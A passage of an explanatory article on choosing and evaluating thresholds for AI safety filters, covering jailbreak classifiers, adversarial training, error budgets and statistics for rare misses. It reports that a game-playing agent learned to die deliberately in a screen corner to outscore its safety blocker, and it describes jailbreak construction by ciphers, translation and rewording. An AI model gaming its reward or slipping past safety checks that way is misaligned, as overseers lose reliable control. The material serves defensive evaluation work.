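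The Neyman–Pearson method doesn't require weights for the two kinds of error, calibrated scores or a known base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows the advantage in a simulation with a simple score and a 5% limit on the error rate of one class, the protected one. When the other class becomes twice as common as the protected class, the threshold that minimises total errors shifts so far that the protected class's error rate reaches 25.7%. The Neyman–Pearson threshold doesn't move, so that error rate stays within the 5% limit.

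Anthropic used a budget of this kind for the filter it described in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues designed it to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from helping with chemical weapons. They tried combinations of thresholds for its prompt and answer classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attempts in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards), subject to three limits:

- On conversations of several turns from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the FPR could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
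- On single-turn WildChat prompts, the FPR could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests too readily, the FPR could rise by at most 5 points.

With the classifiers, the model refused over 95% of 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the computing cost. The team also tested three versions of a classifier made by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions. All three caught fewer jailbreak attempts, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run.

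This was a large improvement with a small drawback, but it depended on the attempts in the test. All 5,681 attempts sought answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so they were less varied than you might expect from so many. The researchers built them by combining published tricks, new ones from their own red-teaming, and changes to the text such as ciphers, translations and rewording. Setting a limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee any particular FNR, which depends on what share of attempts the classifier can catch within that limit.

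A filter that meets the error limit in a test may exceed it in use. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each. For each dataset, they set the threshold so that the observed error rate was just within 5%. The true error rate was within 5% only about half the time, because chance is as likely to make the observed rate too low as too high. Cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, did no better.

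The remedy is to leave a margin that depends on the sample size. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) did this for classifiers that screen emails for phishing. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the margin cut the FPR from 4.0% to 0.8% but doubled the FNR from 6.2% to 12.5%. This was partly because scores from general-purpose language models took only 10 or 11 different values, so the threshold could move only in large steps.

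### Putting a ceiling on misses

If a single miss could be catastrophic, it makes more sense to limit the false negative rate and accept whatever false positive rate results. Tong and colleagues' method allows this because it can limit whichever error matters more.

Applied to a filter, their method takes a set of harmful items that the classifier has not trained on and sorts them by score. The operator sets the threshold at the *r*-th lowest score, so that *r* − 1 of the items are misses. If the true FNR were above a ceiling α, having so few misses among *n* items would be unlikely. The chance that the method picks a threshold with an FNR above α is at most the binomial probability

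the sum over *j* from 0 to *r* − 1 of C(*n*, *j*) × α^*j* × (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items out of *n*. The operator picks the largest *r* that keeps this below an agreed risk, often 5%. Nothing in the calculation depends on how the classifier works or whether its scores are calibrated.

Conformal risk control is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It keeps the FNR below the ceiling on average over all the samples that the operator might have drawn, but not with high confidence for the sample actually drawn. It adds one imaginary miss to the count, so the rule is (misses + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α. Here is how the rules compare for 500 harmful items and a ceiling of 1%, if the scores have no ties:

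| Rule for setting the threshold | Misses allowed among 500 | Chance that the true FNR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed FNR of at most 1% | 5 | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 44% |
| At most 1%, with 95% confidence | 1 | 4% |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends a high-confidence rule when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data. When a miss would be catastrophic, controlling the average across many thresholds is the wrong goal, because an operator deploys only one.

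A threshold just low enough to catch every known harmful item can still miss new ones. *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets its "pessimistic threshold" at the lowest score among 100 harmful texts, and describes the guarantee as applying to the observed data. The next harmful text from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower still. With 95% confidence, the operator can claim only that the false negative rate is below about 3%. Claiming a rate below 1% with the same confidence takes at least 299 harmful items, by a formula in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019), and the much lower limit needed when a miss could be catastrophic takes far more.

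These guarantees all assume that the harmful items in the sample and those in later use are like random draws from the same pool. An attacker who looks for items with low scores breaks that assumption. Also, if the classifier is weak, the only threshold that meets the ceiling may block nearly everything, which would make the FPR intolerable.

Some filters are general-purpose LLMs instructed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", so they have no score to set a threshold on. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes changing the instructions instead and applying the same kind of statistical certification to the result.

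### Letting output quality decide

Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest, and therefore strictest, threshold that met a quality requirement. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for how often raters preferred the filtered text had to stay above 48%, where 50% means no loss of quality. This gave thresholds between 0.0017 and 0.0021. An appendix to the paper attributes the same thresholds to the limit of 0.5 on KL divergence, so it isn't clear which rule determined them.

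This approach suits a system that replaces blocked outputs, because a false alarm matters there only if the replacement is worse. It requires no harmful examples and no estimate of how bad a miss would be, and it gives the most safety available at an agreed loss of quality. It does not show whether that is safe enough, because it would also set a threshold for a poor classifier, which could still miss many injuries.

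Using the lower end of the interval makes the filter looser when the test is small. In the final check on 5,000 prompts, the baseline scored 49.3%, give or take 0.7 points, so the lower end was 48.6%, above the required 48%. With a quarter as many prompts, the margin would have been about 1.4 points, and the same score would have failed because the lower end would have been about 47.9%. An operator who wants a stricter filter may be able to get one by paying for more ratings.

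The test also has to cover the strict end of the range. For prompts that rarely led to a low-scoring completion, the team collected more pairs, up to 100, to have a good chance of including one that a very strict filter would accept. It plotted its ROC curves at 20 thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1, spaced by equal ratios. A search in steps of 0.01 would have skipped the whole region where the filters' thresholds ended up.

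### How the choice goes wrong

An operator who tests a threshold on the same data used to choose it will usually overestimate how well it works. The safe practice is to use separate data to train the classifier, choose the threshold and make the final measurement. Ziegler and colleagues drew new snippets for their final test. Sharma and colleagues measured refusals on production conversations that they had not used to set the thresholds. Their held-out jailbreaks used tricks absent from the training data, but they may have included these jailbreaks in the attempts they used to choose the thresholds. Any resulting bias is probably small, because they had only two thresholds to choose and thousands of attempts.

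Harmless test items can look more or less dangerous than real traffic. If an operator holds the FPR to 1% on prompts written to look dangerous, the filter will probably block far fewer than 1% of everyday questions, and it will miss harmful items that a lower threshold would have caught. If the test contains only everyday chat, the filter may block specialists much more often than the operator expects. Sharma and colleagues used both kinds of prompt, and still found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

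The answers being filtered also change when the operator replaces the LLM that writes them. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.2% on answers from one model and 37.3% on answers from another. A threshold that worked with the old LLM therefore needs retesting with the new one.

A single threshold also assumes that errors are equally harmful in every case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. Approving it loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it is above 2%. By the same reasoning, a filter should have a lower threshold for content about nerve agents than for insults.

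*FlexGuard* (2026) lets each operator choose how strict to be, with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Given a small set of labelled examples, it instead picks the threshold with the best F1 score. F1 is a poor guide when misses are catastrophic, because it doesn't account for how bad a miss is.

Wrongly blocked requests also affect some users more than others, and an overall budget does little to protect specialists such as virologists. If virologists send 1% of all harmless requests and the filter blocks 30% of those, they use only 0.3 percentage points of a 0.5% budget. An operator can set a separate budget for such a group, but a looser threshold for virologists is safe only if the operator can tell who they are.

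## Checking a defence against the simplest baseline, a very low threshold

An operator can reduce a filter's misses just by lowering the threshold, so a technique that needs more resources is worth using only if it does better than that. One such technique is adversarial training, which involves finding items a classifier gets wrong and training it on them. If a team reports fewer misses after months of this work, either the classifier has improved or the filter has just become stricter.

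Lowering the threshold only moves the operating point along the ROC curve, whereas a better classifier has a higher curve and catches more harmful items at the same FPR. Both changes reduce the FNR, so fewer misses could result from either one.

### Two bell curves

Suppose a classifier's raw scores, before any conversion to probabilities, follow two bell curves. Harmless items have an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of *d*, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at *t*,

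FPR = 1 − Φ(*t*)

FNR = Φ(*t* − *d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The larger *d* is, the less the two curves overlap and the higher the ROC curve. Here are the miss rates of a weaker and a stronger classifier at three operating points:

| Classifier | FNR at 1% FPR | FNR at 5% FPR | FNR at 25% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (*d* = 3) | 25% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
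| Stronger (*d* = 4) | 4.7% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

A team running the weaker classifier at an FPR of 25% could truthfully report missing 1.0% of harmful items, while a team running the stronger one at an FPR of 1% would report missing 4.7%. When both run at an FPR of 25%, the stronger classifier misses only about one twenty-third as many harmful items as the weaker one.

Given both error rates, a reader can work out *d*:

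*d* = z(1 − FNR) − z(FPR)

where z is the inverse of Φ. The first team's figures give 2.33 + 0.67 = 3 and the second team's give 1.67 + 2.33 = 4. This formula comes from signal detection theory, which calls *d* the discriminability and the position of the threshold the criterion. It is exact only if the scores really follow two bell curves of equal width.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can hide the difference too. On a test where 74% of the items are harmful, as in the Jev study, moving the weaker classifier from an FPR of 1% to 25% raises its accuracy from 81% to 93%. On traffic where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the same change lowers its accuracy from 99% to 75%. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes this point about a model that judges whether damaged buildings are safe to enter. If a test contains many dangerous buildings, a model can score better on recall, accuracy and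 F1 by raising the alarm more often, without getting better at telling dangerous buildings from safe ones.

### Changes that act like a lower threshold

An LLM that handles refusals itself has no visible threshold, but it can be more or less strict, as if it had one. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 LLMs on safe and unsafe requests while varying the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. They used eight kinds of prompt, including ones that prioritised answering or refusing, and wrote each at three levels of detail.

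The prompts mostly changed how ready the models were to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. After accounting for the other factors, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion but only 8% of that in discriminability. More detailed instructions also made the models stricter, while average discriminability stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

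For a model with a discriminability of 2.4 and the average criterion that Gupta and Tanwisuth found for each kind of prompt, switching from an answering prompt to a refusal prompt would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. An operator who looked only at the unsafe requests would wrongly think the new prompt had made the model better at recognising danger.

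These results rely on fitted bell curves because nobody can vary a decision threshold inside an LLM. The evidence about the three most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, is also limited because they answered only 28 to 30 requests per prompt.

Retraining can have the same effect as a lower threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether a situation calls for an action, such as using a tool. On one existing test, two small models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. The researchers could make a model more likely to act by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. They then trained models to imitate their own altered copies, which made the models more likely to act with no significant change in how well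 they distinguished situations that called for action from those that didn't. Training on correct answers did improve that ability, but it also changed how readily the models acted.

Retraining can accidentally make a classifier stricter, with the same effect as lowering its threshold. Elkan's correction for training data implies that doubling the odds of harm in the data doubles the odds of harm that a well-fitted classifier gives to every item. At an unchanged threshold of 0.002, the new classifier then blocks everything the old one would have blocked at about 0.001, although the ROC curve is the same. Adversarial training adds mainly harmful examples that the classifier wrongly passed, so comparing the old and new classifiers at the same threshold could make the new one look better than it is.

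### What adversarial training added to the injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues avoided this mistake by holding all four of their classifiers, including the baseline, to the same limit on lost quality. The measured FPRs, somewhat below the rough 28% worked out earlier from the share of rejected snippets, make it possible to estimate *d* for each classifier:

| Training data | Misses among 2,447 | FPR | Estimated *d* |
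|---|---|---|---|
| Story snippets only (baseline) | 2 | 25.5% | 3.8 |
| Plus hand-written adversarial examples | 3 | 27.0% | 3.6 |
| Plus machine paraphrases of those | 2 | 27.8% | 3.7 |
| Plus rewrites made with a software tool | 2 | 24.5% | 3.8 |

These estimates are no better than the counts of misses for ranking the classifiers, since one more miss would have lowered the baseline's *d* from 3.8 to 3.7. The last classifier has a slightly lower FPR than the baseline, and with nearly 100,000 harmless snippets the difference is too large to be chance. But its threshold was also slightly higher, which lowers any classifier's FPR, so the lower FPR doesn't prove that it is a better classifier.

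Ziegler and colleagues therefore compared the classifiers' ROC curves across thresholds up to 0.1. At the upper end of that range, the filters let through many more injuries, so a real difference should be easier to see. The team found that adversarial training made no meaningful difference to performance on ordinary snippets. It was somewhat reassuring that performance had not dropped, because the adversarial examples had replaced ordinary training data and looked very different from it.

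However, a classifier has a separate ROC curve for each population of items. Adversarial training made the later classifiers miss fewer injuries in snippets written to fool the filter, and it roughly doubled the time needed to find a new example that fooled them. The filter's reliability on ordinary stories comes from the low threshold.

Some readers of Redwood Research's summary confused the fall in the failure rate with the increase in the effort needed for an attack. One asked how the project could have only doubled that effort when the improvement was three orders of magnitude. Ziegler replied that the three orders of magnitude referred to the fall in the failure rate from 2.4% to 0.002%, which came from filtering. The baseline at its strict threshold had already achieved nearly all of that reduction, which readers could learn only because the results included a row for the baseline.

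### Choosing a task on which the baseline fails

After talking with Ziegler, another commenter, William_S, thought later research could more easily tell how well a technique works by using a task where both kinds of error matter, even if that task is less like the dangerous situations researchers ultimately care about. A "really low classifier threshold" would then no longer be an acceptable baseline, because it would cause too many false alarms. Errors would be much easier to find from the start, and differences in performance would be easier to measure.

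In the bell-curve model, two classifiers are much easier to tell apart at a low FPR. For example, at an FPR of 25%, classifiers with *d* = 3.8 and *d* = 4 would miss about two and one of 2,447 harmful items, respectively. The second classifier has half the FNR, but the counts are too small to show it reliably. At an FPR of 1%, the expected misses are 172 and 115, and the difference is obvious.

Ziegler agreed that this "might have been wise for this project". But he pointed out that the classifiers did not differ much on the ROC plot, even at noticeably higher thresholds. For future projects, he was most interested in tackling the problem directly, by building methods that can find even extremely rare errors.

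His point about the plot answers the suspicion that adversarial training had greatly improved the filter on ordinary stories and that the strict threshold had hidden the improvement. It doesn't quite answer William_S, because the plot stops at a threshold of 0.1 and uses classifiers the team developed for a strict filter. If the researchers had seen hundreds of errors after each experiment, they might have noticed much earlier which ideas helped and made a better classifier.

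Ziegler's preference is also reasonable, because a technique that works where errors are common may do nothing about the last few, which could be of a different kind. If the aim is a filter that never lets a catastrophe through, researchers eventually have to look for errors at the strict setting. William_S's advice seems better for deciding which techniques to develop, because researchers can learn from each trial. They would still need the methods Ziegler wanted before anyone relies on the finished filter.

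William_S's advice is also fairly realistic, because most commercial filters already have to limit both kinds of error. The filter of Sharma and colleagues, for example, was allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals, so their jailbreak test used the kind of task he recommended.

Redwood Research later added a note to its summary saying that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results". Its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* explains that the team originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury. The team expected to need new robustness techniques for this, and expected that removing them one at a time would show which mattered most. On ordinary stories, a plain classifier with a strict threshold came close enough to that aim to leave little room for such a test.

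### A blocker for video games

Low thresholds were used as a defence before Redwood's project. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an AI agent to learn video games by trial and error without ever making mistakes they had defined as catastrophic. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent play and blocked every catastrophic action. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

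The researchers set the threshold on the Blocker's score to keep misses extremely rare, and accepted extra false alarms. They describe starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the game. Like Redwood's limit on lost quality, this procedure gives the strictest filter that still lets the system do its job. When the Blocker stopped an action, it substituted a safe one chosen by a simple rule, such as a fixed replacement.

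In Pong, where the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the filter stopped every catastrophe and the agent still mastered the game. The filter even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Space Invaders, where the agent must not shoot its own barriers, the filter also stopped every catastrophe. Without oversight, an agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

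Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which could happen in many ways. The agent had an incentive to find them, because dying at the right moment let it replay part of the level and earn more points than on the next one. An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no Blocker.

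Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005. The better labels probably raised the ROC curve, since the Blocker had failed in a part of the game that looked different from the rest. But the lower death rate doesn't prove this, because the retrained Blocker may also have been stricter. Separating the two effects would require running both versions at the same FPR, or giving the early version a lower threshold and seeing whether the agent could still learn.

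### When a low threshold is hard to beat

A very low threshold works well when the system has a harmless, easy-to-produce substitute for whatever the filter blocks. In Pong it can move the paddle up, and in fan fiction it can sample another sentence. The filter can then run at an FPR of 25% or more, where even a mediocre classifier misses few bad outputs. A system that can only refuse must run at a much lower FPR, where a better classifier can make more of a difference.

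The baseline also works well only if most harmless items look clearly safe. On the bell curves, a filter with an FNR of 1% blocks 4.7% of harmless items if *d* is 4, 25% if *d* is 3, 63% if *d* is 2 and 91% if *d* is 1. When harmful and legitimate requests look alike, as they often do in virology, a strict threshold soon amounts to blocking the whole subject.

The LLMs that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested had an average *d* of about 2.4 on requests that included many innocent ones written to look dangerous. If the bell-curve assumption holds that far out, a model with that *d* would have to refuse about 47% of the safe requests to refuse 99% of the unsafe ones. On such requests, a technique that lets the model refuse more unsafe requests without refusing more safe ones helps far more than a stricter threshold.

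A low threshold also fails when the classifier is confidently wrong. Suppose that the stronger classifier above gives one harmful item in 200 a score from the harmless bell curve. At an FPR of 25%, the FNR rises from 0.04% to 0.42%, and these items account for nearly all of it. Blocking half of all harmless items still leaves an FNR of 0.25%. Any further cut in the FNR requires the same proportional cut in the harmless items that pass, which is no better than removing items at random.

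Only changing the classifier, or adding a second safeguard that fails on different items, can deal with errors that even a very low threshold misses. In Road Runner, one such error occurred in the corner of the screen, and people later found sentences that fooled Redwood's classifier just as thoroughly. So if the filter will face attackers, a good result for the baseline on ordinary items is no reason to skip work on robustness.

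### Running a fair comparison

The first step is to decide what the classifiers must have in common. If the system refuses when the filter blocks something, every classifier should have the same false positive rate on the same harmless items. If the system replaces blocked outputs, the quality of the delivered outputs should be equal across classifiers. Redwood matched quality this way when it timed attacks on its classifiers, and Ziegler told a commenter that the thresholds therefore differed slightly. Using the same threshold for every classifier is not a substitute, because their scores aren't comparable.

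The next step is to run the undefended classifier under the same limit, with its threshold as low as the limit allows, and give it its own row in the results table. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that two trained guard models had their best F1 scores at thresholds of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5. A new technique that beats such a guard at 0.5 may not beat it at a better threshold. The test also included a general-purpose LLM acting as a filter, whose results hardly changed with the threshold. Matching the FPR may be impossible for a baseline like that, and researchers should report this with the comparison.

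If the undefended classifier belongs to someone else, its full curve may be unavailable, but the two can still be compared by reading the new filter's curve at the classifier's published FPR. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, does this for each competitor and dataset. It acknowledges that choosing the matching threshold on the same items it then scores slightly inflates the product's results. The vendor assumed an FPR of 1% for competitors that published none. A comparison at an assumed FPR has little value, since the assumption could determine which product does better.

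*BioFirewall* (2026) uses the same method to compare a classifier for genetic sequences with general-purpose LLMs. Under one interpretation of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, the model caught 28% of the hazardous sequences at an FPR of 1.5%, while the classifier caught 92% at the same FPR. The test had only 362 harmless sequences, so that FPR was based on about five false alarms. The classifier could not be matched in this way to an LLM that raised no false alarms.

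Comparing classifiers at a single matched FPR is not enough, because their ROC curves can cross. Suppose a third classifier gives harmful items an average score of 4, like the stronger classifier above, but with twice the spread. At an FPR of 1%, it misses 20% of harmful items, while the weaker classifier misses 25%. At an FPR of 25%, it misses 4.8%, while the weaker classifier misses only 1.0%. Someone who tested both only at 1% would choose the wrong one for a strict filter.

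Many papers report the share caught at a fixed low FPR. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) traces the practice to research on privacy attacks, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. Some of those attacks had good average accuracy but could not identify a single record at a very low FPR, and in 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting results at FPRs such as 0.1%. *Reasoning's Razor* found that letting a model reason before its verdict can raise accuracy but lower recall at such low FPRs.

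That end of the curve is the one to examine if false alarms are the main worry. A filter against catastrophes will run at the other end, so the report should also show the FPR needed to bring the FNR down to 5%, 1%, 0.1%, and lower if there is enough data. FNRs of 1% and 0.1% are at almost the same height on an ordinary ROC plot, but a logarithmic scale for the FNR makes the difference visible.

The published rates must also come from counting verdicts under the rule the filter will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked a public filter for AI agents. The filter's code had estimated error rates by linear interpolation between known thresholds. One configuration had a reported false positive rate (FPR) of 50%, but a direct count gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%. The direct count changed the FPR in 19 of the 21 configurations. A comparison with another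 filter set to a 50% FPR would have been meaningless.

Matched operating points can also stop matching when the guarded LLM is updated. Some filters are small classifiers that read the LLM's internal activations, so an update changes their inputs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) keeps the threshold fixed through such an update and counts the filter as damaged if its FPR at least doubles or falls to half or less. After a shift that large, a change in the number of misses is weak evidence about the classifier until someone resets the threshold and matches the operating points again.

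## Measuring misses that almost never happen

Nearly all the information about a filter's false negative rate comes from its misses, and a very low threshold leaves hardly any to count. Ziegler and colleagues found only two or three misses for each classifier among 100,033 snippets. Redwood Research worked out that at the baseline's failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure would mean labelling about 30,000 ordinary examples, which would cost about $10,000.

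### What two or three misses can establish

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval gives the range of true rates consistent with an observed count. Its upper end is the FNR at which a count this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the FNR at which a count this high or higher would have the same chance.

| Misses among 2,447 | Observed FNR | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
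| 2 | 0.08% | 0.01% to 0.30% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.03% to 0.36% |

With two misses, the upper end of the interval is about 30 times the lower end. The test supports a claim that the baseline catches at least 99.7% of injurious snippets from this source. The observed figure is 99.92%, but the test doesn't support a claim of 99.9%, because an FNR of 0.1% is well inside the interval. Christiano hoped to go far beyond 99.99%, which corresponds to an FNR of 0.01%, right at the lower end of the interval.

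We can conclude even less about which classifier is better. If the counts of two and three came from separate test sets, the baseline's FNR could be anywhere from one eighteenth to almost six times the other classifier's. The same counts would be unsurprising whether the hand-written adversarial examples had halved the FNR, doubled it or left it unchanged.

The team's published intervals for the failure rate start at zero, which can't be right for a filter with two known misses. They come from the bootstrap, which redraws the test set many times from its own items and recalculates the rate each time. About one redraw in seven contains neither miss, so the 2.5th percentile of the results, which is the lower end of the interval, is zero. If a test had no misses, every redraw would give zero and the interval would run from 0 to 0. An exact interval is safer with counts this small.

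### How many harmful items a claim takes

If a filter's true FNR is *p*, the probability that it catches all *n* harmful items in a test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Even catching all 2,447 of Redwood's injurious snippets would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the FNR was below about 0.12%.

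Someone planning a test can turn the rule round. To certify an FNR of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the filter must have no misses among at least

*n* = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α)

harmful items. The table uses 95% confidence, the injury project's base rate of 2.4% and Redwood's price of about 33 cents a label, with one label per snippet.

| FNR to certify | Harmful items without a miss | Random snippets to label | Cost |
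|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 12,500 | $4,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 125,000 | $42,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1.25 million | $420,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 12.5 million | $4.2 million |

A filter has to be much better than the ceiling to have a good chance of passing. With 3,000 harmful items and a ceiling of 0.1%, a filter with a true FNR of 0.05% will miss at least one item, and so fail, 78% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, it needs an FNR of about 0.0035%. The tester can allow one miss by using about 4,740 items, but has to decide this beforehand. Adding items until the result looks good enough would invalidate the stated confidence.

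### How many it takes to compare two classifiers

Suppose a researcher hopes that a new technique has halved the FNR. A common plan is to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, using a separate test set for each classifier. If the two FNRs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each set needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

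harmful items. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes about 430 per classifier. Starting from 0.08%, the baseline's observed rate of 2 in 2,447, it takes about 58,000.

The expected number of misses is nearly the same in both cases, about 45 for the weaker classifier and about half as many for the stronger one. A strict threshold makes misses rarer, so the researcher has to go through far more items to collect them.

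About 2.4% of random snippets are injurious, so collecting 58,000 injurious ones means labelling about 2.4 million snippets, which would cost about $800,000. Two separate test sets would cost $1.6 million. Redwood's test set had 2,447 injurious snippets, which was enough to detect a halving of the false negative rate only if the weaker classifier's rate was at least about 1.9%.

Scoring both classifiers on the same test set, as Ziegler and colleagues did, halves the labelling. It can save more if the classifiers tend to miss the same items, because only items that one catches and the other misses count towards the difference. In the best case, the new classifier catches half of the baseline's misses and makes no new ones. The researcher then needs about 19,000 injurious snippets, which means labelling about 800,000 random ones at a cost of about $270,000. If the classifiers share no misses,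 the researcher still needs about 58,000 injurious snippets.

A researcher who only wants to know which of two classifiers has fewer misses can label just the snippets on which they disagree. If both block a snippet or both let it through, its label can't change the difference in their miss counts. The classifiers still have to run at matched operating points, or the test may only show which one is stricter.

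### When the labellers make mistakes too

In the injury test, labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the snippets, or nearly 200 for each of the baseline's two misses. A third person settled these disagreements, so 0.39% isn't the error rate of the final labels. But labellers who agree can both be wrong, and a few errors in the final labels would be enough to change the count of misses.

Label errors can raise or lower the number of misses counted. If the labellers call a harmless snippet injurious and the filter passes it, it counts as a miss. The baseline passed about 73,000 harmless snippets, so wrong labels on 1 in 10,000 of them would have produced about seven false misses. There were only two misses in total, so this can have happened at most twice.

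If both the labellers and the filter overlook an injury, the test counts the snippet as harmless and correctly passed. Two such snippets would have doubled the baseline's number of misses, and the results don't show how many there could have been. Labellers and the filter probably tend to miss the same injuries, because an injury that a story only implies is hard for both to spot. A larger test set narrows the interval around the measured FNR, but the measurement still leaves out these shared misses.

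A miscommunication with the labelling company also left test labellers without the "Unsure" option, so they had to label borderline snippets as either injurious or not injurious. Labellers disagreed far more often, on 10.2% of snippets, when the snippets came from people trying to fool the classifier.

Checking the misses counted in a test takes little work because there are so few, but finding overlooked misses is harder. Careful readers could recheck a random sample of passed snippets, but if only a few of the 73,000 contain overlooked injuries, the readers would have to recheck most of the snippets to find them.

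### Testing at a looser threshold

The easiest way to get more misses is to raise the threshold during the test, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they compared ROC curves. On the bell-curve model, a classifier with a *d* of 3.8 has an FNR of 1.9% when its FPR is about 4%. At that threshold, Redwood's test set would have been large enough to detect a halving of the FNR.

Predicting the FNR at the strict threshold from a result at a looser one assumes that the scores follow the same pattern at lower values. This fails if the classifier is confidently wrong about a few harmful items. In the earlier example, a classifier with a *d* of 4 gives one harmful item in 200 a score from the harmless bell curve. At an FPR of 1%, its FNR is 5.2%, and the items with harmless-looking scores cause only about a tenth of the misses. Someone who fitted two bell curves to that result would predict an FNR of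 0.05% at an FPR of 25%, but the true figure is 0.42%, about eight times as high.

### Looking harder where harm is likely

A tester can also reduce the number of labels needed by choosing items that are more likely to be harmful. If Redwood had tested on snippets picked by the rules of thumb it used for training, about 10% would have been injurious, so it would have needed a quarter as many labels. But the injurious snippets those rules pick, such as ones with "sliced" near a weapon, may be easier to classify than others, and the measured FNR would then have been too low.

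Weighting can correct for this if the tester knows each item's chance of selection. Suppose a filter passes a million items, 50 of them harmful. A slower model marks 10,000 of the million as suspicious, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. The tester labels all the suspicious items and a random tenth of the rest, and counts each miss found in that tenth as ten. This takes 109,000 labels, and the estimate is typically off by about 10. Labelling 109,000 items chosen at random would typically give an estimate that is off by about 20. The gain depends on the slower model catching harmful items that the filter misses.

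Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this idea, known as importance sampling, to a model's answers. They wanted the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of [*h* × (probability of the answer from the real model ÷ its probability from the altered copy)]

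Here *h* is 1 if an automated judge labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

The team tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 1.6% of the queries led to a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each query, 74% of the queries produced at least one. Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

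The agreement is least certain for the rarest answers. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples, and the team's comparison excluded queries whose samples contained no harmful answers. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, a true probability of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000.

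A low estimate for one query may not hold for another with the same meaning. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the queries, the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings.

### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). Ziegler and colleagues later cited that paper when they suggested using the method to measure very reliable classifiers.

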